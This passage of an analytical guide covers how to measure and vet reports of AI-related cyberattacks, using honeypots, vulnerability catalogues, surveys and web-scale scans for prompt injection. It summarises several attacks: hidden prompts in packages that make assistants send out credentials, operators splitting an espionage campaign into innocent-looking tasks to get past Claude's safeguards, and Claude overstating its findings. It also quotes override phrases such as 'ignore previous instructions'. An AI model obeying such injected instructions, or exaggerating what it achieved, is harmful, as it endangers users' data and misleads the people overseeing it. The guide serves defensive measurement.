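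The 15,000 attempts had no victims, because VulnCheck had put all the targets online as decoys, or canaries. The company also searched the internet for real Langflow servers that were still vulnerable and found hundreds, so even if attackers had broken into all of them, there would have been far fewer victims than attempts. The success rate against the canaries does not carry over to real servers, because at least one canary ran an old version with automatic login switched on, and a careful administrator would have avoided both.

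Source addresses are equally unreliable as a count of attackers. In late August, VulnCheck's British canaries began to record attacks through another Langflow flaw. SecurityWeek reported more than 360 attempts, and Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* put the number of addresses at roughly 20, in six countries, mostly Russia. Those addresses might belong to one person with rented servers or to 20 separate groups. An address shows only the country of the machine, which may itself have been hijacked. When the cryptocurrency miner used VulnCheck's canary to look for other targets, any target would have recorded an attack from VulnCheck's address. In the six-hour credential theft, the AI rotated its addresses automatically and worked from inside the victim's cloud systems. Counting addresses can also give too low a number, because many people can share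 one through a proxy. To count attackers, analysts have to compare tools, infrastructure and behaviour, as Reiter and his colleagues did for two attackers.

Other companies' Langflow decoys produced very different totals. TrendAI recorded 1,180 attempts on one part of the program between May 2025 and July 2026, about 80 a month. Sysdig saw attacks from six addresses in the 48 hours after one flaw was disclosed, and four of them belonged to the first wave of automated scanning. The companies used different numbers of decoys and counted different things, so their totals cannot show whether attacks on Langflow were rising. Counts from a single network that kept its decoys unchanged for a year would be more informative.

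Honeypots overrepresent automated attacks on any system that can be reached, and they miss attacks aimed at a particular company. They also miss most attacks that depend on a user, because a decoy server has no employee to download a fake chatbot, and no AI assistant to read a malicious email unless someone builds one. Honeypots work well for detecting attacks on Langflow because its users often leave it open to the internet. Companies like VulnCheck sell their data, so each attack they record also helps them market it.

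### Lists of exploited vulnerabilities

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the best-known list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear action that defenders can take. An entry means that an agency with no commercial interest found the evidence reliable, but it does not prove that anyone suffered harm, because CISA counts attempted exploitation, even against a honeypot.

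A flaw's absence from the KEV catalogue is much weaker evidence than its presence. Reiter and colleagues listed 12 Langflow vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited by mid-August 2026, and only six of them were in CISA's catalogue. CISA added those six between 0 and 157 days after VulnCheck did, with a median of 17 days. Sysdig had seen attacks through one of them before CISA listed it. If VulnCheck's evidence is sound, an analyst who relied only on the KEV catalogue would have missed half of the 12 exploited flaws. VulnCheck has an obvious reason to publish a longer and faster list than CISA's free one. CISA has reasons to be careful, because US federal agencies must act on its entries, and since June 2026 they have had only three days to fix the most dangerous flaws.

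The dates on these lists are not necessarily the date of the first attack. For one authentication flaw, attack code was public in early January, but CrowdSec's *Langflow Authentication Bypas Moves From Disclosure to Live Exploitations* says the company released its detection rule on 1 April and first saw exploitation on 9 April. The rule could not have flagged an attack in February. VulnCheck's entry for the flaw gives the same date, 9 April, so it probably relies on CrowdSec, in which case the two count as one source. For another flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2026-9198* (2026) includes a CISA assessment dated 17 July that marks exploitation as active, but CISA did not add the flaw to the KEV catalogue until 4 August.

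The catalogue also records only whether attackers have used a flaw, not how often. CrowdSec found it difficult to estimate the breadth of one Langflow campaign even with data on its victims. A list of CVEs can also include only flaws in specific products. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that could leak data without a click from the user, has a CVE number, but indirect prompt injection as a class does not. Fake download pages and phishing emails written with a chatbot don't have CVE numbers either.

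### Scans of public content and repositories

Researchers can scan web pages, software packages and AI models for signs of an attack, as Google did when it searched archived web pages for hidden instructions. Unlike most other evidence, a scan has a known denominator, which is the number of items searched. Scans cannot reach private emails and documents, where an attacker may prefer to hide an instruction. They also cannot show whether an AI system ever read a page or followed the instructions hidden in it.

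Package repositories give stronger evidence of intent, because anyone can read the code and see what the attackers wanted. Sophos describes a campaign called SANDWORM_MODE, in which attackers uploaded at least 19 packages with names close to those of real developer tools. The packages contained hidden prompts that made AI assistants collect passwords and keys and send them to the attackers. This is clear evidence of first use for a malicious form of indirect prompt injection, but the packages all belong to one campaign. Download counts are a poor measure of the number of victims, because security scanners and automatic mirrors download packages too. Collections of malware samples, such as the dataset from the research group Unit 42, also don't show how many machines a sample reached.

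Counting public exploit code has become less useful. Help Net Security reported that hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online after PHP's developers fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026. People had apparently generated them with language models. Someone had to test each one, and a count of published exploits would have wrongly suggested a surge in danger.

Scanners usually find more suspicious items with broader search terms, and a large count makes a better headline for a researcher or vendor. Repository owners would rather report a small count or a quick removal.

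### AI incident databases

Incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. They are useful for finding cases and comparing accounts of the same event. But journalists write about famous products and strange failures, so a deepfake of a politician is more likely to be recorded than an LLMjacking bill that a company quietly paid. Most databases publish in English and rely on volunteers or automated summaries, which introduce errors like the miscount in the OECD entry on memory poisoning.

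What counts as one incident also varies. A database can record Microsoft's report on 31 companies as a single incident, and do the same for one chatbot that insulted a customer. A rise in entries may mean more attacks, more press interest or one more person entering reports. The organisations that run the databases have less commercial interest than a security company, but they need to show that AI incidents are worth tracking.

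### Criminal forums and leaked chats

Analysts can watch criminals buy, sell and complain on forums. Sophos has followed their attitudes to generative AI since 2023. It found sellers of access to Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, a recruiter looking for a prompt engineer, and buyers who gave good reviews to voice bots for fraudulent calls. Others dismissed AI or worried that it would take their work. A purchase is good evidence of preparation, but an advertisement is weaker evidence. Sophos thought one seller mentioned Claude in an advertisement for an attack tool partly to look modern.

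Forum numbers are especially suspect because sellers exaggerate to attract buyers. Sophos cites IBM X-Force's claim that more than 300,000 ChatGPT logins were for sale in 2025, and a forum user's claim to have 20 million. Nobody has confirmed the second figure. Forum monitoring can also miss activity, since skilled groups may avoid open forums and analysts read some languages better than others.

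Leaked internal chats are more candid because the people writing them did not expect outsiders to read them. Chats from the ransomware group The Gentlemen confirmed that its members used generative AI for tasks such as writing scripts. This is good evidence about one group, but leaks happen only when someone is careless or angry, and the group may not be typical.

### Surveys

A survey can reach organisations that never call an incident responder or buy a security product, but it records only what people noticed and are willing to admit. In a survey by Saviynt and Cybersecurity Insiders that Sophos cites, 95 per cent of security managers doubted that they could detect or contain the misuse of AI tools, so their estimates of how often it happens would mostly be guesses.

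*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains that a few answers can also determine a survey's estimate of losses, because a few victims suffer most of them. In a US Federal Trade Commission survey of identity theft, two answers would have added $37.3 billion to the national estimate, more than tripling it, but the Commission checked them and discarded them.

Suppose a researcher surveys 1,000 companies out of 200,000 about losses from attacks on AI agents, so each answer represents 200 companies. Nine respondents report losses of $2,000 each, one reports $500,000, and the other 990 report no losses.

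- The nine smaller answers add 9 × $2,000 × 200 = $3.6 million to the estimate.
- The large answer adds $500,000 × 200 = $100 million.

The researcher publishes an estimate of $103.6 million, more than 96 per cent of which comes from one company. If that respondent typed one zero too many, the correct estimate is $13.6 million. Errors of this kind do not cancel out, because nobody can report a negative loss to offset an exaggerated one.

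Yes-or-no questions are safer but still tend to overstate rare attacks. If five of 1,000 companies have had an attack, and 1 per cent of the others say yes by mistake, about 15 will say yes. The survey's estimate is then three times the true rate, although 99 per cent of the unaffected companies answered correctly. Vendors commission many of these surveys, and a frightening percentage helps them sell. Shame and fear of lawsuits lead to underreporting, especially if the respondent's employer might see the answers.

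### Mandatory incident reports

Laws that require companies to report incidents could correct some of these biases, since companies would no longer choose what to disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours.

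The definition is narrow. It covers the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether it qualified would depend mainly on whether it involved this kind of deception. A prompt injection that stole a company's email would not qualify.

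The Office must publish anonymised totals every year starting in January 2027, so the law has not yet produced any public statistics. The individual reports are exempt from California's public-records law.

The EU AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025. A serious incident means death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act does not oblige the AI Office to publish the reports. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants, have a separate duty to report to national authorities. But according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and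 August 2028, so this duty will probably produce little evidence before then.

Older laws cover some of the gap. If an AI assistant leaks Europeans' personal data, the company responsible usually has 72 hours to tell a data-protection authority, but it may not know or mention that a hidden prompt caused the leak. All mandatory reports depend on the company noticing the incident and deciding it meets the definition of a reportable one. Companies have good reason to read definitions narrowly, because a report can lead to an investigation, so the reported totals will probably be too low.

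### Matching attacks to sources

An analyst can save time by starting with the sources where an attack would leave a trace. If no available source could show the attack, finding nothing is hardly evidence that it is rare.

| Attack class | Most useful sources | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection in public content | Scans of web pages and packages; AI providers' records | Whether an assistant obeyed the instruction |
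| Indirect prompt injection in private email or documents | Email security data; AI providers' records; prompt logs, where companies keep them | Most attempts in companies that keep no prompts |
| Jailbreaks and direct prompt injection | AI providers' records; forums | Use of models on private hardware |
| Memory poisoning | Scans of links in email and on web pages; AI providers' records | Whether the assistant stored the instruction and acted on it later |
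| Training-data poisoning | The developer's own data checks; scans of public datasets | The attacker's purpose, and nearly all successful cases |
| Malicious packages and model files | Repository scans; endpoint telemetry | Real victims among the downloads |
| Fake AI software | Endpoint telemetry; incident-response cases | Victims without a security product, especially at home |
| Flaws in AI servers such as Langflow and Ray | Honeypots; the KEV catalogue and similar lists; network telemetry | Targeted attacks, and the number of separate attackers |
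| Copying a model through repeated queries | AI providers' records | Slow copying spread over many accounts |
| LLMjacking | Cloud bills; incident-response cases; forums | Small thefts that nobody notices on the bill |
| Phishing and malware written with AI | AI providers' records; leaked chats; occasionally incident-response cases | AI's part in most attacks |
| Intrusions run by AI agents | Incident-response cases; AI providers' records; attackers' exposed servers | Careful operators who use their own models |

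## Checking whether a reported case is a real attack

Any of these sources can report an AI attack that was really a university experiment, a company testing its own defences, or an ordinary crime wrongly labelled as an AI attack. Five questions identify most of these cases. Asking them in this order saves time, because you can often answer the early ones from the report, while the later ones can take days.

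1. Was there a real target?
2. Was the actor malicious?
3. Did the AI make a difference to the result?
4. Can anyone outside the organisation that reported the case check the evidence?
5. Do all the published accounts go back to one source?

A report that fails one of these tests may still be accurate and useful. An experiment shows that an attack works, and ordinary malware does harm even if it is wrongly labelled an AI attack. The analyst only has to keep such cases out of the count of confirmed AI attacks.

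### PromptLock, ransomware without a victim

In late August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files for ransom. PromptLock sent fixed prompts to a freely available language model, which wrote scripts to search the victim's files, copy some of them out and encrypt them. A function for destroying files seemed unfinished. ESET had found Windows and Linux versions on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and have antivirus products scan it.

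A file on VirusTotal shows only that somebody had a copy. In this case, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, researchers at New York University's engineering school had built the file as a prototype called Ransomware 3.0 to show that language models could carry out a complete attack. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the team uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing, and that ESET found it without knowing where it came from.

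PromptLock had a working AI component but no victim and no criminal behind it. Outsiders could check the evidence because ESET published hashes of seven files. On 3 September, ESET added a note saying that academics had contacted it and that their prototype closely resembled the samples. Copies of the post saved during its first week lack that note.

ESET wrote that it had not seen PromptLock in actual attacks, and in a press release on 27 August ESET (2025) called the program a proof of concept, though it added that the threat was very real. But Tom's Hardware reported in *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* that ESET had claimed to find PromptLock "in the wild". The OECD's monitor also lists the prototype, in *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), although it harmed nobody. The monitor covers hazards as well as incidents, so counting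 its entries does not give the number of attacks.

ESET still describes the PromptLock samples as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That describes the technology fairly, but in a threat assessment PromptLock belongs at the demonstration stage.

### What Unit 42 found in 405 samples

Classifying one file took help from the people who wrote it. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), a study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tries to classify hundreds. The team collected 405 malware samples from VirusTotal, published research and the company's own file-analysis service. Each sample had some connection with AI, though sometimes a slight one. For example, a cryptocurrency miner qualified if its file name contained "ChatGPT". The team then searched customers' records for each sample, excluding test accounts.

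Only 12 of the 405 samples (3 per cent) had appeared on customers' computers. Unit 42 concluded that proof-of-concept code, security tests and researchers' submissions made up the overwhelming majority of AI malware. The table below lists some of the signs it based this on. The doubts in the last column are not Unit 42's, but they follow from how people write and share malware.

| Sign | What it suggested to Unit 42 | Why it is not conclusive |
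|---|---|---|
| A ransom address from which nobody could recover the money | Proof of concept | A criminal may use a placeholder during development |
| Settings that aim the program at its own machine or at private network addresses | Proof of concept | Malware that spreads inside a company also uses private addresses |
| Detailed debugging messages left switched on | Proof of concept | Criminals can be careless too |
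| A single upload from a university or security research group | Proof of concept | Researchers also upload malware they have collected from victims |
| Folder names containing "research", "mal" or "analysis" | Research or malware analysis | The name may come from whoever collected the file |
| Repeated uploads of one file by one organisation, often in office hours | Security testing | Staff dealing with a real attack may submit a file several times |

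Several of these signs in the same file are strong evidence, and the ransom address is hard to explain in a finished product. A folder name alone proves very little.

Some of the samples that never appeared on customers' computers were ordinary malware presented under the name of an AI brand, like most of Sophos' confirmed cases. Unit 42 does not say what share of the files these were, but it acknowledges that they are a real threat to anyone who downloads them. It would be wrong to say that 97 per cent of the samples were research or tests, because an unknown number came from criminals.

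The 3 per cent figure is also less current than the title suggests. Unit 42 published the study on 25 August 2026, but the records from customers' computers run only from December 2024 to June 2025. The team does not say when the 405 samples first appeared, and files created after June 2025 could not appear in those records. The study therefore does not show whether AI malware became more common in the following year, when Sophos and Google found attackers running AI agents.

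The figure of 12 is better read as a minimum. The records cover only Palo Alto's own customers, and other defences may stop a file before it reaches their computers. The search also relied on hashes, which are codes calculated from a file's exact contents. Changing a single character changes the hash, so the search would have missed malware rebuilt for each victim. Customers' network records, which go back to June 2024, contained 15 to 20 of the samples.

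The count of 12 samples also has a small inconsistency. The text describes seven variants of the FunkSec ransomware, but the table lists eight. The table is probably right, because the other four families have one sample each and only eight brings the total to 12. The error does not change the conclusion, but anyone who copied "seven" into a dataset would be one sample short.

Counting samples also doesn't measure how many victims each one reached. One of the 12, an installer for a recipe-finding program called Recipe Lister, appeared at more than 50 organisations and set off about 9,600 alerts. Unit 42 does not give the number of organisations for the other 11. If each reached only one, Recipe Lister would account for 8 per cent of the samples found on computers but about 80 per cent of the organisations. However, Unit 42 reports that its products stopped Recipe Lister everywhere, so these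 were failed attempts.

Unit 42 found 12 of 405 known files on its customers' computers in the seven months to June 2025. SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* reported that roughly 97 per cent of the samples never left a sandbox (an isolated test environment), a research repository or an internal test. Unit 42's own summary makes a nearly as broad claim, and both go further than the data support.

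### Whether the AI made a difference

An analyst can check whether AI mattered by imagining the same attack without it. PromptLock would not have worked, because it needed a model to write its scripts. A fake ChatGPT installer would have worked the same way using another popular brand's name. Most cases lie in between, where AI may have saved the attacker time without changing what happened to the victim.

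By this standard, some of Unit 42's 12 samples hardly count as AI malware. The team calls Recipe Lister a trojanised AI application, but describes no AI function in it. Another sample imitated part of a Chinese security product. Unit 42 included it because it arrived alongside AI-branded bait, and SecurityWeek notes that its behaviour did not depend on AI. A third was disguised as a Dropbox installer. Unit 42 writes that attackers use AI tools to produce such code quickly, but offers no evidence that they did so for this file.

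FunkSec is a better candidate, since several research teams believe that a language model helped to write it. Unit 42 also thinks the developer's pace of seven builds in six days suggests AI assistance. This is weak evidence, because a programmer making small changes to an existing program can easily build it seven times in an afternoon. AI help rarely shows in the finished file, so the analyst will often have to record "unknown".

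The same question matters even more for counts of thousands of attacks. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) claimed that AI drove 80.83 per cent of ransomware attacks, or 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the working paper in April 2025. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a company that sells cyber-risk products.

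We can reconstruct the figure from one of the paper's tables, which lists the number of attacks by each of eight ransomware groups that the authors considered users of AI. LockBit has 815, RansomHub 548 and Akira 314, and the eight numbers add up to exactly 2,272, so the authors counted every attack by these groups. In the body of the paper they attributed the attacks to groups that use AI, which matches what they counted, but in the summary they claimed that AI drives the attacks. By the same method, if a gang once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all of its attacks that year would count as AI-driven.

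The evidence that the groups used AI was thin too. For four of the eight, including LockBit and RansomHub, the table's footnotes cite CISA advisories, none of which mention AI, according to Gooding (2025). Those four groups account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, or three quarters. The authors also gave WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered malware, but both were worms from 2017 that spread without AI.

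The total of 2,811, which the paper presents as all recorded ransomware attacks, seems to cover only ten groups. Another table in the paper gives yearly figures for ten groups, and their 2024 figures also add up to exactly 2,811. Play and Medusa, the two groups left out of the AI count, account for 539 of those attacks. If the total does cover only these ten groups, the 80 per cent figure is the other eight groups' share of the ten groups' attacks. Even if every attack by those eight had used AI, the figure would not show what share of all ransomware attacks did.

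Security researchers criticised the paper in October 2025. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, Kevin Beaumont dismissed the findings as almost complete nonsense and Marcus Hutchins mocked the methods. Techzine reported that critics could not see how the authors had established that AI was involved, and that MIT Sloan had removed the paper and given the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. According to an editor's note above Church's article, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, MIT Sloan removed references to the paper, which was "being updated following recent reviews". The paper gives us no way to estimate how often ransomware gangs use AI, though none of this shows that they avoid it.

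### GTG-1002 and the missing indicators

Outsiders could examine the ransomware figure in detail because the authors had published their tables. Outsiders had much less information to examine when Anthropic disclosed its espionage case in November 2025.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, which it calls GTG-1002, that the company identified as Chinese and state-sponsored. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless and had Anthropic's coding agent carry them out, mostly with open-source tools. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scanning a system to breaking into it.

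If this account is correct, the targets were real, the actor was malicious and the AI did much of the work. The group targeted about 30 organisations, but Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. Claude had often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work, so an analyst who counted successes from its messages would have overcounted.

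Anthropic also estimated from the speed, volume and pattern of requests that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but it did not define a unit of work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. Measured by time, people did about 1 to 14 per cent of the work in those examples, but their share would be much larger if measured by decisions, because the attack could not continue without their approval. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported on researchers who doubted the figure.

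The main complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file hashes that other defenders can look up in their own records. According to CyberScoop, Beaumont said that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that the report left little room for outside validation. BleepingComputer asked for technical information about the attacks and got no answer. One critic it quoted suspected that indicators would have shown only open-source tools that existing products already detect.

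Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold some details. Indicators can identify victims or reveal how a company caught the attackers, and rented internet addresses soon become useless. An attack that uses common tools also leaves few distinctive files. But Anthropic could have published a redacted log or asked one of the affected organisations to confirm the intrusion. It said that it had informed the authorities and shared information with affected organisations, so some people could check parts of the account in private.

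In June 2026 Guru and colleagues returned to the case in Anthropic's study of banned accounts. They gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score and wrote that it had compromised government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. They said that Anthropic regularly shares technical indicators with partners in government and industry, but not which indicators it had shared about this group. The study adds detail to the original report but cannot confirm it, because both come from the same company and probably from the same logs.

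### Many reports, one source

The AI Incident Database, which groups press coverage of each event under a single entry, lists 34 reports about GTG-1002. A news article that retells Anthropic's account confirms only that Anthropic published it. The same applies to the campaign's entry in MITRE's ATT&CK, which gives the same month, approximate number of targets and four sectors as Anthropic's account.

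Circular reporting occurs when one claim appears in several places and readers mistake the copies for independent evidence. It can do more damage than a single false report, because each copy tends to sound more certain than the one before. In mid-2025, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) told members that research had determined that AI powered 80 per cent of ransomware attacks. In September, Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, assured readers that the figure came from comprehensive "real-world data". A company that found the paper, the newsletter and the article in October would have had three references that all relied on the same flawed calculation.

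Copying is easy to spot when reports share an unusually precise figure. Two teams that counted ransomware attacks separately would be unlikely to both arrive at 80.83 per cent. Shared mistakes are even better evidence of copying, since two authors are unlikely to miscount in the same way by chance. Vague claims are harder to trace, and the analyst may have to follow links and publication dates back to the earliest version.

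It also helps to check what evidence each account adds. BleepingComputer reported that nobody had answered its questions, which is independent evidence about Anthropic's openness but not about the attack. SecurityWeek's article on Unit 42 contains no new measurements, so SecurityWeek and Unit 42 count as one source for the 3 per cent figure. A report from one of GTG-1002's targets, based on the target's own logs, would count as a second source even if it appeared a year later and disagreed with Anthropic on some points.

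### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence analysts often use the Admiralty scheme, which rates the source with a letter and the information with a number. The ratings are separate because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular claim is correct. The scheme began in British naval intelligence and later spread to NATO forces and police.

| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
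|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by independent sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on the source's record, access to the facts and motives. The number depends on whether the claim makes sense, fits what else we know and has support from other sources. F and 6 mean that the analyst has too little information to judge, not that the source or claim is very bad. One example is a new forum account that nobody has dealt with before.

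For GTG-1002, Anthropic deserves a B for its account of what happened inside its own service. It has the records, and it disclosed that attackers had got around its safeguards, which a company has little reason to invent. It doesn't deserve an A because it also sells Claude and recommends AI for defence in the same report. Its grade should be lower for claims about other developers' models, because it suggests that the case probably reflects patterns across all leading models while acknowledging that it sees only the use of Claude.

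The report contains several claims, and they do not all deserve the same number:

- **A group used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations: B2.** The account is detailed and plausible, and later cases with other AI agents make it more so, but they are different attacks and cannot confirm this one.
- **The group worked for the Chinese state: B3.** Anthropic published the conclusion without the evidence for it. MITRE's entry is more cautious and refers to a "likely China nexus".
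- **The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work: B3.** Heavy automation is easy to believe, but the percentage depends on a unit that Anthropic did not define.

Another analyst might reasonably give the first claim a 3 because of the missing indicators. The grades are judgements, useful mainly for showing colleagues where they disagree. They also make analysts less likely to accept a weak claim because its source is famous. Many analysts would give a B to a research centre at MIT, but the claim that AI drives 80 per cent of ransomware would still get a 5.

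A rating of 1 needs particular care, because circular reporting can make almost any popular claim look confirmed. The first claim could rise from B2 to B1 if one of GTG-1002's targets published its own records of the intrusion, but another article about Anthropic's report would not raise it.

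## Turning detections into a prevalence figure

A prevalence figure shows how common an attack is by giving the share of a stated population in which the attack turns up during a stated period. Individual cases can't show this, however carefully an analyst checks them. Most mistakes in calculating the figure come from using the wrong numerator or denominator.

Indirect prompt injection on the public web is a useful example because two teams searched the same archive a few months apart and described the results very differently. Khodayari and colleagues concluded that injections in web pages are widespread, while Google found mostly pranks, self-promotion and amateur experiments.

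### Two searches of one archive

The archive is Common Crawl, which publishes a new snapshot of the web about once a month. According to Google, each snapshot contains 2 to 3 billion pages, mostly from static sites such as blogs and forums. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that disallow crawlers, so it contains little social media.

Google first searched for well-known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Many matches came from research papers and security articles that quote such phrases to explain them. Google then used Gemini to assess whether the suspicious text belonged in the document, and people reviewed the results.

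Many of the remaining injections were pranks. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes one that tells AI assistants to tweet like a bird. Other site owners gave AI summarisers useful context, promoted their own business or tried to keep AI readers away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of prompts tried to steal data, and some told the assistant to delete the user's files. Google considered these malicious prompts simple and thought the deletion commands unlikely to work. It reported a 32 per cent rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026 but gave no totals, so readers cannot calculate prevalence from its post.

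Khodayari and colleagues did publish totals. They processed about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion URLs on 24,834,442 hosts. A URL is the address of one page or file, and a host is the named server that delivers it, such as www.example.org. The team collected typical injection phrases from earlier research and reports, then added variants with different verbs and objects, bringing the total to 3,963. It searched for all of them at once in the pages and the response headers, which are lines of technical information that a server sends with a page.

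### From matches to confirmed cases

The search produced 27,860 matches in Common Crawl. For each one, Khodayari and colleagues extracted the surrounding text and recorded the match's position on the page. They grouped matches that shared the same phrase, context and position so that reviewers could judge each group as a whole. The reviewers inspected and labelled a random sample of 1,000 groups to learn what common false alarms looked like, then applied those labels to similar groups. They opened representative pages in a browser, prioritised hidden text, and reviewed the remaining cases one by one. A match counted if the text served as an instruction to an AI system and wasn't a quotation or an explanation.

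After this review 12,075 matches remained, or 43 per cent. That percentage combines matches that reviewers judged with matches in response headers, which the team accepted without further review because a phrase like "ignore previous instructions" has no normal function there. In Common Crawl, 5,408 of the confirmed injections were in headers set by the site's operator. If those were all the header matches, the reviewers judged the other 22,452 matches and confirmed 6,667 of them, or 30 per cent.

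The rule for headers is reasonable, but it means almost half of the confirmed cases got the lightest check. The trackr.live technical blog post *Half the Validated Prompt Injections in a Web-Scale Corpus Rode in HTTP* suggests that test servers, research systems and copied configurations could also put such phrases in headers. It adds that a header can affect an AI agent only if the agent's software passes it to the model.

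A different phrase list would also have changed the 43 per cent. More general phrases would have found more real injections but also far more tutorials, so the share of matches that were real would probably have fallen. The percentage applies only to this search, so other teams cannot use it to correct their own counts.

### Prompts, pages or hosts

For Common Crawl alone, the page rate is 9,676 ÷ 1,200,000,000, or about 8 per million. The host rate is 285 ÷ 24,834,442, or about 11 per million.

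| What to count | Confirmed | Rate | Share of candidates confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 12,075 | 10.1 per million URLs | 43% |
| Pages | 9,676 | 8.1 per million URLs | 48% |
| Hosts | 285 | 11.5 per million hosts | 29% |

About one page in 124,000 contained an injection, and one host in 87,000. The two rates are close largely by coincidence. The average host in the crawl had 48 pages, and the average affected host had 34 affected pages. If every affected host had used the same prompt on thousands of pages, the page rate would have been far higher and the host rate would have been the same.

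The unit also affects who appears to be responsible. Khodayari and colleagues divided the injections by origin into text from the site's operator, text from people who post on someone else's platform, such as employers with job advertisements, and comments by ordinary users. Comments account for only 127 of the 9,676 pages (about 1 per cent), but those pages are spread over 81 of the 285 hosts (28 per cent), so commenters look like a major group only to an analyst who counts hosts.

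The team recommends hosts as the main unit for operators' injections, since one setting can affect a whole site. For platforms, it recommends also counting pages, because each page may have a different author. This is sensible, although neither unit measures how many people are involved. One person can run 50 hosts, and one template can spread to many sites whose owners have had no contact with each other.

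Page counts are especially sensitive to a few large sites. One template, which asks the AI to tell a story about a given topic, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Nearly all of those pages must come from Common Crawl, because the study's other sources had barely more than one page per host. Excluding the two hosts would lower the page rate to about 7 per million but barely change the host rate. Treating the 9,676 pages as independent would give a margin of error of about 2 per cent either way, which is much too narrow.

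None of these units measures how often an AI assistant encounters an injection. An assistant that read 10,000 randomly chosen pages a day would encounter one about every 12 days, but assistants mostly read pages selected by a search engine or a user. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular domains and the highest concentration between ranks 100,000 and 1,000,000. An assistant that stays on popular sites should therefore encounter fewer injections than the average suggests. Rates were raised even on some popular domains in categories such as job listings and shopping, so an agent that screens vacancies might encounter more.

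### Results that cannot enter the rate

The study's headline figure of 15,387 injections combines 12,075 from Common Crawl with 3,312 from Censys and Shodan, two services that find servers by scanning internet addresses. These services can find servers that no web page links to, which Common Crawl would miss.

Khodayari and colleagues queried both services with their injection phrases, so all 3,346 results contained a match. The team confirmed nearly all of them, but that confirmation rate does not measure prevalence, because the search left out servers without a match. Adding these results to a random sample of servers would overstate prevalence for the same reason.

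The mistake is easy to make because the study's abstract gives the 1.2 billion URLs and the 15,387 injections in the same sentence. Dividing the combined 2,042 hosts by the 24.8 million hosts in Common Crawl gives 82 per million, which is seven times too high, as trackr.live points out. The same mistake raises the page rate by only 21 per cent, so an analyst who checked only the page rate might miss it.

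Much of that inflated host rate would come from a single template, which tells an AI to repeat a fixed piece of text indefinitely. The template appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of the combined total. Common Crawl contributed only 285 hosts altogether, so at least 733 of the 1,018 must come from Censys and Shodan. Almost the same number of hosts, 1,017, had a header called X-LLM, which suggests that most of these cases are one header setting copied from server to server. A single hosting company or software package could have produced all of them.

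The same imbalance affects the share of candidates confirmed. Across all three sources, the reviewers confirmed 15,387 of 31,206 candidates, or 49 per cent, compared with 43 per cent in Common Crawl. The share rose because the added results were of a kind that the reviewers nearly always accepted, not because the search became more accurate.

The extra results are still useful for learning what kinds of injection exist. An analyst could also use them to calculate a separate prevalence figure for internet-facing servers, but would need to know how many servers Censys and Shodan had searched.

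### Correcting for imperfect detection

Any automatic search misses some real cases and flags some innocent ones. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests, and it works just as well for web pages. It uses four quantities:

- **P** is the true prevalence, which we want to know.
- **A** is the apparent prevalence, the share of all items that the search flags.
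- **Se** is the sensitivity, the share of real cases that the search flags.
- **Sp** is the specificity, the share of innocent items that the search leaves alone. The false-positive rate is 1 − Sp.

The flagged items consist of real cases that the search caught and innocent items that it flagged by mistake:

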